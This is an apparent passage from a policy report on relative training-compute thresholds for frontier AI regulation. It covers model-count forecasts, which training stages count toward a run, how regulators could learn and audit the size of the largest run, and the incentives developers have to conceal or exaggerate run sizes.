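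### Counts from earlier years

The record of past models is better evidence than the simulations because it doesn't depend on assuming that the count is stable. Kumar and Manning counted the models within one order of magnitude of the largest run and found 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The average is 13, close to their forecast, and all four counts fall within their 90% interval. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the count shows no upward trend.

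But four years is a short record, and the highest count is almost three times the lowest. Kumar and Manning also took the division of computation among model sizes from a period that includes these years, so the comparison shows that their method can reproduce the data behind it, which is a much easier test than predicting later years. Models that developers never disclosed are missing from both sides of the comparison.

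Epoch AI's own forecast, published a month after Kumar and Manning's, gives less reason to expect the number of covered models to stay stable. It covers "notable" models, which Epoch AI defines as those that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost a great deal to train, or mattered historically. In the median year since 2010, three of these models used more than a tenth as much computation as the largest training run up to that point. That number has grown by about 11% a year, although Epoch AI describes the trend as weak.

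If the trend continues, the band will cover 11 models in 2030, which implies about 7 in 2026 and 9 in 2028. In a conservative scenario, where only one or two developers can afford the largest runs, the number stays at 3. In an aggressive scenario, where investment is spread among many developers, it reaches 56.

Part of the gap between Epoch AI's historical median of 3 and Kumar and Manning's average of 13 comes from the choice of years. The median covers years back to 2010, and Epoch AI's researchers note that the number of models near the frontier increased rapidly between 2019 and 2024. They also leave out models that fail the notability test or for which they have no estimate of training computation. The plausible range for a band of one order of magnitude runs from 3 models a year to more than 50, so relying on either forecast alone would give a drafter a misleading sense of precision.

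Epoch AI also tested its method by withholding recent data. With data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by five on average across four high fixed thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. An error of five matters a great deal to a regulator expecting seven models, but hardly at all to one preparing for the 235 models above 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI predicts by 2030 in its central scenario.

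### How many models there are in 2026

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The list includes nothing released after mid-2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 is higher.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 x 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 x 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. xAI later released a third, Grok 4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 such models by the end of 2026. Epoch AI predicted about 30 by the start of 2027, or 10 in its conservative scenario.

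Much of this gap must reflect missing information, since leading developers now rarely disclose how much computation they use, but some of it is real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why growth in the largest runs paused in 2025. OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and serving users. Meanwhile, developers had found that additional training in reasoning improved their models at a much lower cost.

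Anthropic has supplied more direct evidence. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Another forum member replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, Anthropic has added fewer models to the count above 10^26 FLOP than its position as a leading developer would suggest.

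The known record has hardly moved either. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, already named Grok 4 as the largest model, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still named it a year later. With Grok 4 as the reference, Epoch AI's estimates give the following counts, which include models from all years up to mid-2025:

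| k | Threshold (FLOP) | Models with estimates at or above it, including Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.6 x 10^26 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 x 10^25 | 7 |
| 32 | 1.6 x 10^25 | 20 |

Eight more models on the list have no numerical estimate, and some of them probably belong in the lower two rows. Several others are very close to a threshold or exactly on it. Claude Opus 4 just misses the narrowest band. Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra are in the middle band only because their estimates equal its threshold. Where Epoch AI infers computation from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so nobody outside the companies could say with confidence which of these models the rule covers.

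Widening the band from k = 10 to k = 32 almost triples the number of models in the table but raises Kumar and Manning's yearly median by only about half. The two Grok models used far more computation than most others, so a narrow band below them is nearly empty. The simulations smooth out such gaps because they divide computation among sizes in the same proportions every year.

The pause also exposes a weakness in the argument that growth does not affect the count, which holds only if all developers' training runs grow at the same rate. When the largest run stops growing, a relative threshold stays fixed, so other developers catch up and enter the band. The next record can then push them out again. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Such a run would double the reference and, with k = 10, raise the threshold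 to 10^26. A new model trained with as much compute as most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then fall outside the rule. Some of those Claude models may already be below the current threshold of 5 x 10^25.

### From a regulator's capacity to k

A drafter can start with the number of models the regulator can examine in a year. Suppose it employs 12 evaluators in teams of four, and a team needs two months per model. The three teams can then examine 18 models a year. Setting 15 x log10(k) equal to 18 gives k = 16, which is the widest band the regulator could handle if Kumar and Manning's median is right.

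A staffing plan based on the median is too optimistic, because the true number of models has an even chance of being higher. At the top of the 90% interval, a band of one order of magnitude brings in 35 models a year. If the count there also rises in proportion to the width of the band, 35 x log10(k) = 18 gives k = 3.3. With the same 12 people, the government could therefore set k anywhere from 3.3 to 16, depending on how much risk of a backlog it accepts.

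Ongoing duties reduce these values further. Suppose the regulator must keep monitoring every covered model, and a year of monitoring takes a tenth as much work as a new examination. If N new models are covered each year, then after four years the regulator has N models to examine and 4N to monitor, which takes as much work as 1.4N examinations. A capacity of 18 examinations a year is then enough for about 13 new models, and the median forecast gives k = 7.

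The drafter also needs to check that the law and the forecast count models the same way. Epoch AI counts a model and any versions developers make by training it further as one model. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because R1 started from V3. EU guidelines similarly count a modified model as new only if the modification took more than a third of the original computation. If a regulator instead had to examine every released version, and developers released three versions of each model, the expected 15 examinations a year would become 45.

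Because the forecasts are so uncertain, two values of k would be safer than one. An examination takes the regulator months but a notification takes only hours, so the law could require developers to notify the regulator of every model within a factor of 32 of the largest run, about 22 a year on the median forecast. It could require a full examination only for models within a factor of 3.2, about 7 a year. The regulator could use its remaining capacity, 11 examinations in this example, on models from the wider band that seem unusually capable for their size.

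## Deciding which computation counts toward a run's size

Under a relative rule, the regulator measures the computation used in the reference run to set the threshold, then measures the computation used for another developer's model to see whether it reaches that threshold. Pre-training usually accounts for most of both figures, but developers also use computation in later stages, especially reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Leaving a stage out of the count lowers both the threshold and the model's figure, though not always in the same proportion.

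Suppose lab A has completed the largest run to date, with 8 x 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 2 x 10^26 of reinforcement learning. Lab B has used 0.7 x 10^26 and 0.5 x 10^26. If only pre-training counts and k = 10, the threshold is 0.8 x 10^26, and B falls outside the rule. If both stages count, the threshold rises to 1.0 x 10^26, but B's figure rises to 1.2 x 10^26, and the rule covers it. The table adds two more labs, with all figures in units of 10^26 FLOP:

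| Lab | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Covered if only pre-training counts (threshold 0.8)? | Covered if both count (threshold 1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.9 | No | No |

Counting another training stage under a fixed threshold can add covered models but not remove them, whereas under a relative threshold it can do either, and lab C's model is removed. Reinforcement learning adds 25% to A's pre-training figure, 71% to B's and 6% to C's, so counting it moves B closer to the leader and C further away.

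Lab D is below the threshold if the regulator counts only pre-training for both labs, or every stage for both. But if the regulator uses A's pre-training to set the threshold at 0.8 and compares it with D's total of 0.9, the rule covers D. This mismatch could easily happen if the regulator estimates A's run from the model's size and training data, which captures only pre-training, while D reports every stage. In a treaty, two governments could produce the same mismatch by applying different national rules to their own companies.

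### What existing rules count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed counting rules. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

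The American texts are much shorter. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives is nearly identical but uses the term "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters. Such a change may require no training computation.

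| Computation | Counts under the Commission's guidelines? | Counts under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but not the training of separate models that score the attempts | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | Unspecified |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No | Unspecified |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
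| Failed experiments | No | Unspecified |
| Running the finished model for users | No provision | No provision |

Even for pre-training, two developers can follow the same rule and get different totals. The Commission lets them calculate the number of operations from either the model's design or the chips used. Developers sometimes repeat the prediction step to save memory, and the guidelines exclude this repetition. Repeating the whole step raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight, so a chip-based count that wrongly included it would be a third too high. If the developer of the largest run made this mistake, the threshold would rise by a third for everyone.

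The guidelines also accept estimates that a developer believes are accurate to within 30%, and a relative rule depends on two such estimates. Lab A could report 14 x 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 10 x 10^26, and lab B could report 0.93 x 10^26 for a run that used 1.2 x 10^26. Both errors are within the margin, but together they would put B well below the threshold of 1.4 x 10^26.

### Synthetic data and distillation

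Synthetic data are text or other material that an AI model generates, and developers increasingly train new models on them. If the data are not public, the Commission counts the computation used to generate them, including the computation for samples that the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

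Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates 100 trillion tokens, and the developer uses the best 10 trillion to train a model with 200 billion parameters. Generating the data takes two operations per parameter and token, or 2 x 10^26 FLOP. Training takes six operations per parameter and token, but the model is smaller and uses a tenth of the tokens, so this takes only 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP. With lab A's total as the reference, training alone is far below the threshold, so the new model is covered only if data generation counts. The developer could also avoid coverage by publishing the data, since the Commission leaves out public synthetic data. It does so because developers may be unable to distinguish them from other public material.

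In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model toward the small model's total. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^27 FLOP for internal use, then distils it into a product whose own count is 3 x 10^25. If the internal model is the reference run and k = 10, the lab's own run sets the threshold at 10^26. The product falls outside the rule, although it may have much of the larger model's ability.

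If a larger model's training counted toward the size of a distilled model's run, the definition would cover every model distilled from that larger model, however small and weak. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises a similar question about synthetic data from a larger model and leaves it open.

As first signed, New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act's definition as including only the threshold of 10^26. A relative rule could follow the original act and cover any model distilled from a covered one, if the distillation used more than some minimum amount of computation.

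### Modified models and the one-third rule

If a developer continues to train its own model, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the total. The size of the reference run can therefore grow while the model is on the market.

A company that modifies another company's model has a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 x 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that uses more than 10^26 FLOP to modify it becomes the provider of a new model. If the original posed systemic risk under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that the new model does too.

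The European Commission chose a proportion because any given modification takes more computation on a model with more parameters. An earlier California bill set a fixed threshold instead. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it covered models that a developer made by using at least 3 x 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model. The two limits are nearly equal for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but for one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU's limit is 11 times higher.

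The EU test depends on knowing the size of the original run. If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate that size, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For an original run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP, this would lower the limit from 1.7 x 10^26 to a fiftieth of that. Companies that make fairly small changes to a model can therefore take on duties because its developer kept the training computation secret.

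The Commission accepts that few modifications so far are large enough to meet the test. The drafter of a relative threshold has a more immediate problem, which is whether to count the original model's training computation toward the total of a company that modifies it. A start-up might add 10^24 FLOP to an open-weight model trained with 2 x 10^26. The total is twice lab A's threshold, but the start-up contributed only 0.5% of it. SB 53 appears to avoid this result by applying its duties only to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to exceed the threshold. The one-third rule would also exclude the start-up.

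When a developer merges several models by combining their parameters, the Commission adds up the computation used to train them. Merging two separately trained models of 6 x 10^26 FLOP each would therefore give a total of 1.2 x 10^27 FLOP, enough to replace lab A's model as the reference. The threshold would rise by a fifth even if the merged model were useless, and merging would cost the developer almost nothing. A drafter can prevent this with a separate provision that excludes merged models from the choice of reference run.

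### Experiments and computation at the time of use

Developers run many experiments before they train a final model. The Commission excludes experiments that contribute to the final model only through what researchers learn, such as how to train more efficiently. This leaves out a great deal of computation. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, including final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. But one experiment may inform several models, and there is no obvious way to divide its computation among them. Counting experiments would probably also raise the leader's total more than its rivals' totals. The threshold would rise with the leader's total, so the rule would cover fewer rivals.

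Computation at the time of use poses a harder problem, because a model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice do not account for this. In Ansari's illustration, a model that answers in a single pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain a certain ability, while a model that uses more computation on each answer may need only 10^24. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and k = 10, the threshold is 10^26, and the second model is below it by a factor of 100.

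Adding the computation used to run a model to its training count would mostly measure how popular the model is. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens a day uses about 7 x 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is more than the largest known training run, but the model is no more capable at the end of the year than at the start. A better approach is to evaluate models with a generous allowance of computation per task. Ansari similarly concludes that training thresholds are useful for initial screening, but that regulators also need rules for how companies run their models.

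### When the largest run does not produce the best model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, even counting the stages after pre-training, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Developers had typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for later stages. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason, which allowed developers to cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new reasoning training match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older methods.

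OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes this would have required more experiments, data and time than the company could manage while its competitors were catching up.

Other large models have disappointed too. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the largest of its time but did not clearly beat rivals' best models. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The mismatch between computation and capability seems to have continued into 2026, when some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than a fifth as much computation as Grok 4, the largest known run.

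Epoch AI's illustration shows how such a gap affects a relative threshold, if training cost is used as a proxy for computation. The older type of model costs $202 million to train and the newer type costs $22 million. With the largest run as the reference and k = 10, the threshold is $20.2 million, so the rule just covers the newer model. With k = 3.2, the threshold is about $63 million, and the rule doesn't cover the newer model, although it is as good as the leader. Even with k = 10, the rule doesn't cover a model that a rival trains for $15 million by copying the new method.

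Measuring from the best current model would cover that rival, because the threshold falls to $2.2 million once the newer model takes the lead. But the regulator would suddenly have to deal with every model between $2.2 million and $20.2 million, including old ones that were never near the frontier. The threshold would also be unstable whenever two leading models are about equally good, since a slight change in a benchmark score could switch the reference model and move the threshold by a factor of nine. A threshold based on the largest run to date never falls, so developers can plan around it more easily, but one expensive failure can keep it too high for years.

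In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to start growing again, because developers could not keep expanding the later stages of training so cheaply. It cites an estimate that the computation used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts with 1% of the computation used for pre-training would equal pre-training after eight months.

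### A simple count or a full one

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training computation. Research on scaling laws relates a model's performance to its pre-training, so it doesn't support a threshold that includes other stages. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Developers, often at different companies, also fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring the total after each round would be impractical.

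With percentages that small, a relative threshold hardly depends on which count the drafter chooses. If reinforcement learning added 14% to the leader's figure and nothing to a rival's, the distance between them would grow by 14%, which is small compared with a distance factor of ten. The choice matters more as the later stages grow. Even a small stage can have a large effect, since Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. If a stage uses 1% of the computation and improves the model that much, neither count reflects the improvement.

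Brundage and colleagues use pre-training computation as their example of how an indirect measure can go wrong. Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have become more important since regulators adopted that measure. They conclude that any rule for deciding which AI systems to audit must be open to revision, because a measure that works now may not work in a year.

A pre-training count suits a relative rule because the size of the reference run is final once pre-training ends, and outsiders can estimate it from the model's parameters and data. But a developer can stay below the threshold by moving computation into reinforcement learning, as lab B does. A full count prevents this, but the reference can then change after release, and the leader has more influence over it. If lab A raised its reinforcement learning from 2 x 10^26 to 12 x 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would double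 to 2 x 10^26 and lab B would fall below it. Under a pre-training count, the threshold would stay at 0.8 x 10^26.

A drafter can use both counts if every developer, including the leader, reports each stage separately on the same form. The regulator would compare pre-training with pre-training and total with total, and the rule would cover any model within the band on either comparison. In the original example, it would cover B because of its total and C because of its pre-training, but not D. This would cover more models than either count alone, so a regulator with a fixed number of staff would need a slightly smaller k.

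## Finding out how large the largest run is

A developer subject to a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs to know only the size of its own run. Under a relative threshold, it also needs to know R, the size of the largest run, which is usually a competitor's secret. If the competitor withholds that figure or gets it wrong, the threshold will be wrong for every developer.

### What companies and their legal filings disclose

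*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The averages are not strictly comparable because the indicators and the group of companies changed, but some companies did stop publishing figures. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute as 6 x 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

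Developers are most secretive about frontier models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of American models have not directly reported training compute in recent years, so it is undisclosed for close to 100% of leading American models. For several of their largest recent models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld the figures outsiders need to calculate compute: the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training.

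Publishing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal how much compute was used to train it either. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) write in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that exact FLOP counts are available for open-source models, but their table lists the training details of one such model, Mistral, as undisclosed.

Existing laws fill little of this gap. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to show that the model passes this threshold, but not by how much. Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The AI Office could learn the size of many large runs this way, but the Act requires the Commission to publish only a list of the models that pose systemic risk. The Act applies to models that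 companies place on the EU market, so it is doubtful that a company must report a model it keeps for its own use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks and incident reports, but neither requires a developer to state the size of a training run. A company that accepts that it is a frontier developer under either law reveals that it has started or finished a run above 10^26 FLOP, which gives outsiders a minimum for R. SB 53 also requires large developers to give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these summaries need not include a FLOP count.

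The revoked Executive Order 14110 came closer to what a relative threshold needs because it required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters. Ansari concludes that the order proved such reporting administratively workable, although nobody had tested whether companies would report accurately if they had a reason to mislead.

### Estimates from outside

When developers don't disclose the size of a training run, most people rely on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods, including counting operations from the model's design and data, which researchers prefer. If they lack those details, they work from the hardware, typically assuming that a large run achieves 30% to 50% of the chips' top speed. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, the developer had disclosed about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip had a top speed of 1.25 x 10^14 operations per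 second, so at 30% of that speed the run used about 8.1 x 10^21 FLOP.

If even the hardware is secret, researchers infer compute from benchmark scores. They plot the scores of models with known compute, fit a curve, and read off the amount of compute that would normally produce the new model's score. This method overestimates the compute used to train an unusually efficient model.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what each label would mean for an estimate of that size with k = 10.

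| Label | Possible error either way | Range for R (FLOP) | Range for the threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 1.7 x 10^26 to 1.5 x 10^27 | 1.7 x 10^25 to 1.5 x 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 5 x 10^25 to 5 x 10^27 | 5 x 10^24 to 5 x 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 1.6 x 10^25 to 1.6 x 10^28 | 1.6 x 10^24 to 1.6 x 10^27 |

Epoch AI gives its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative estimate, because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the training time. Estimates this rough can show a trend over ten years in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, but they are a poor basis for a legal threshold. Even a "confident" estimate leaves a ninefold range in which a developer could not tell whether the rule applied to its model.

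### Models that stay inside the company

Epoch AI's estimates also miss models that companies never release. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for scores that matched those of models known to be that large, and an unreleased model has no score on them.

Unreleased models have become a large part of the problem. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Anthropic had already described one, Model 2, in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many "exploratory versions" that it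 trains without intending to release.

None of this gives a FLOP count, and a more powerful model doesn't necessarily come from a larger training run, so Model 2 may have used less computation than Grok 4. But the largest run could equally have produced a model that only its developer knows about.

The available hardware gives a rough upper limit on a hidden run. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, built by Amazon, has the computing power of 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, the whole site could complete the following in 90 days:

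700,000 x 10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 million seconds = 2.2 x 10^27 FLOP

That is more than four times the known record. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, supports a similar figure. The title refers to the number of runs per month in December 2025, and Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to more than double that number by the end of 2026. Gupta and colleagues use a third-party estimate that GPT-4 took 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, 40 such runs a month come to 2.6 x 10^27 FLOP in three months.

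A company is unlikely to devote a whole site to one run for that long. Developers also use their chips for experiments, generating synthetic data and training models they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. These totals show which companies had enough capacity to set a record, but not whether any of them did.

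### Which way an error pushes the threshold

If a developer keeps the largest run secret, the rule covers more of other developers' models. Suppose the largest run used 3 x 10^27 FLOP, but the largest known run used 10^27. With k = 10, the regulator sets the threshold at 10^26 instead of 3 x 10^26. The rule then covers models between those two figures, which it would have left out if the regulator had known about the larger run.

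An exaggerated figure raises the threshold. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and its developer reports 3 x 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 3 x 10^26 FLOP, and the duties no longer apply to models between those two levels.

An error in R has the same effect as a different distance factor:

effective k = k x (true R / reported R)

If k is set at 10, reporting only a third of the true R has the same effect as raising k to 30, and reporting triple the true R has the same effect as lowering it to 3.3. Under the rule of thumb fitted earlier to Kumar and Manning's forecast, 15 x log10(k) new models a year, the regulator would have about 22 or 8 models a year to examine, respectively, instead of 15. If a developer exaggerated R by more than a factor of ten, the threshold would be higher than any real run and the rule would cover nobody.

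For a regulator worried mainly about missing dangerous models, secrecy about R is the less harmful error, since it leaves more models under scrutiny. It also adds work. A regulator with 22 models to examine would spend a third of its time on models that the legislature had meant to leave alone. But the hidden model itself escapes scrutiny, and it may be the most capable of all.

### Who gains from a wrong figure

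The developer of the largest run cannot exempt its largest model by misreporting the run's size, because R is always larger than R / k. It can exempt the model by concealing that it exists, which also keeps the developer's plans from competitors and leaves some of them with duties they should not have.

Hiding its largest run can keep a company's smaller products under the rule. Suppose a company keeps a model of 3 x 10^27 FLOP for internal use and sells one of 2 x 10^26. If it reports the internal run, the threshold rises to 3 x 10^26 and the rule no longer covers the product. If it hides the run, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the product is still covered. The company will compare the burden on the internal model with the burden on the product. A drafter who wants honest reports should therefore keep the burden of reporting a run small and attach the heavier duties to later steps, such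 as using the model widely or releasing it.

| What happens | Effect on the threshold | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader hides a record run | Too low | The leader, which avoids duties for that model | Developers between the false threshold and the true one |
| The leader exaggerates a run | Too high | Developers just below the new threshold, and the leader's own smaller products | The public, if models that need examination escape it |
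| Someone disputes a true, higher figure | Too low until the dispute ends, if the old figure stands meanwhile | Governments that want wide coverage, and companies that want their rivals covered | Developers that the new threshold would free |

These incentives give the regulator some help in detecting concealed runs. A developer with a run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP would be exempt from the rule if R were above 2 x 10^27, so it has good reason to report evidence that a competitor has completed a run that large. The regulator should have a formal way to receive such evidence, including from employees and chip suppliers.

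No one has a similar incentive to dispute an exaggerated figure. The leader's competitors benefit from it, and so do their governments if they want those companies to have fewer duties. The regulator must therefore check high figures itself. It must also distinguish false reports from real runs that were deliberately made oversized, which call for limits on how fast the threshold can move.

### A procedure for reporting

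The developer with the largest run is always above the threshold, so regulators can find R by requiring reports only from developers at or above it. No threshold exists yet for the first calculation, so the law could instead require every developer with a run above a fixed figure, such as 10^25 FLOP, to report its largest run.

A developer would report twice. Before starting a run that it expects to reach the threshold, it would state the planned computation, the number and type of chips, their location and the expected dates. Within two weeks of finishing, it would report the total computation it actually used in each stage of training. Only the second report should affect R, because plans are easy to file and an ambitious one would otherwise raise the threshold for everyone.

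The reporting duty has to cover internal models explicitly, and it should depend on the size of the run, not the developer's description of it. Otherwise a company could leave out a model like Model 2 by calling it exploratory. For the same reason, a developer should report a run that it abandons after passing the threshold, but that run should count towards R only if the developer keeps using the resulting model.

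The reports would go in confidence to a technical body, either a unit of the national regulator or, under a treaty, a joint secretariat. On a fixed date, the body would find the largest finished run, divide its size by k and publish the result, without naming the developer or publishing the run's size. It would need strong security because its files would contain every leading AI company's training plans, which are more valuable to a competitor than the size of a finished run.

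An audit can concentrate on the report that sets R, because a mistake in any other report affects only one developer. The auditor would calculate the run's size from the model's design and again from the hardware records, and ask for an explanation if the two differed by more than 30%, the margin that the European Commission accepts for estimates. Suppose a company reports 3 x 10^27 FLOP at a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of top speed the run would take 124 days, so the auditor should find about four months of records for the whole site. If the company said the run took 45 days, the report would be false, because even at top speed the site could complete only 2.7 x 10^27 FLOP in that time.

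Concealed runs are harder to audit. Final training runs use a minority of a developer's research computing, so a hidden run could pass as a collection of experiments. The auditor would need to compare a list of every job above a certain size, whatever its purpose, with the chips' total working hours. A register of large clusters would help. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and using that threshold would limit the register to a manageable number of sites.

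The law also has to state what happens when a report is missing. Suppose the last verified R is 10^27, and a company has filed nothing since, but outsiders estimate that it has completed a run of 3 x 10^27. If the body adopts the estimate, it releases other developers from coverage on weak evidence, but if it keeps the old figure, those developers stay covered because a competitor didn't report.

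A cautious fallback is to keep the last verified figure unless the lower end of an outside estimate's 90% interval exceeds it. If the estimate is 3 x 10^27 with an error of a factor of three, the lower end is 10^27, which does not exceed the verified figure, so the threshold would not move. An estimate of 6 x 10^27 with the same error would raise R to 2 x 10^27. To encourage reporting, the law could also cover all models, regardless of size, from a company that failed to report, until it files.

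### What a published threshold gives away

Anyone who knows k can calculate the secret size of the largest run by multiplying the published threshold by k. If the body publishes a threshold of 3 x 10^26 FLOP and k = 10, the largest run took 3 x 10^27 FLOP. A rise in the threshold on 1 April would also show that somebody finished a record run during the previous three months. Only a few companies own or rent enough chips for such a run, so competitors could often guess which one it was.

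The body could keep the threshold secret and tell each developer only whether its planned run is above it. This would give R only limited protection, because a developer could ask about several imaginary runs. Each answer halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so four questions would narrow a tenfold range to one whose top is about 15% above its bottom. Developers also couldn't plan around a known threshold.

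Rounding gives better protection. The body could round the threshold down to the nearest figure in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, so that 3 x 10^26 becomes 2 x 10^26. Readers would then know only that R is between 2 x 10^27 and 5 x 10^27. The drawback is slightly wider coverage. In this example, the effective distance factor becomes 15 instead of 10, which adds about three models a year.

Even a rounded threshold would reveal more to the public about the size of the largest run than most of Epoch AI's estimates do. Companies may object, but any rule that gives developers a usable number in advance will reveal something about R.

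### Checking a figure in another country

Within one country, a regulator can demand records and punish a company that falsifies them. Under a treaty, governments must also judge figures from companies they cannot search, whose own governments may be helping them mislead. Two surveys from 2026 examine the available methods. Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware-based mechanisms by how close they are to use, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a computing facility can become before inspectors can no longer find it.

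| Method | State in 2026 | What it shows about a reported run |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Work for sites above about 10 megawatts | Whether a site is large enough for the run |
| Power records | Work for rough estimates | An upper limit on the computation, but not its purpose |
| Cloud billing records | Work, with the provider's cooperation | How many chip-hours one customer used |
| Software that recognises training from chip activity | Works if the operator cooperates | Which chips were training a model |
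| On-site inspection | Works, but takes many staff | The chips present and the operator's records |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Needs research | Whether the declared run took place as described |
| Counters built into chips | Need research | The number of operations performed |

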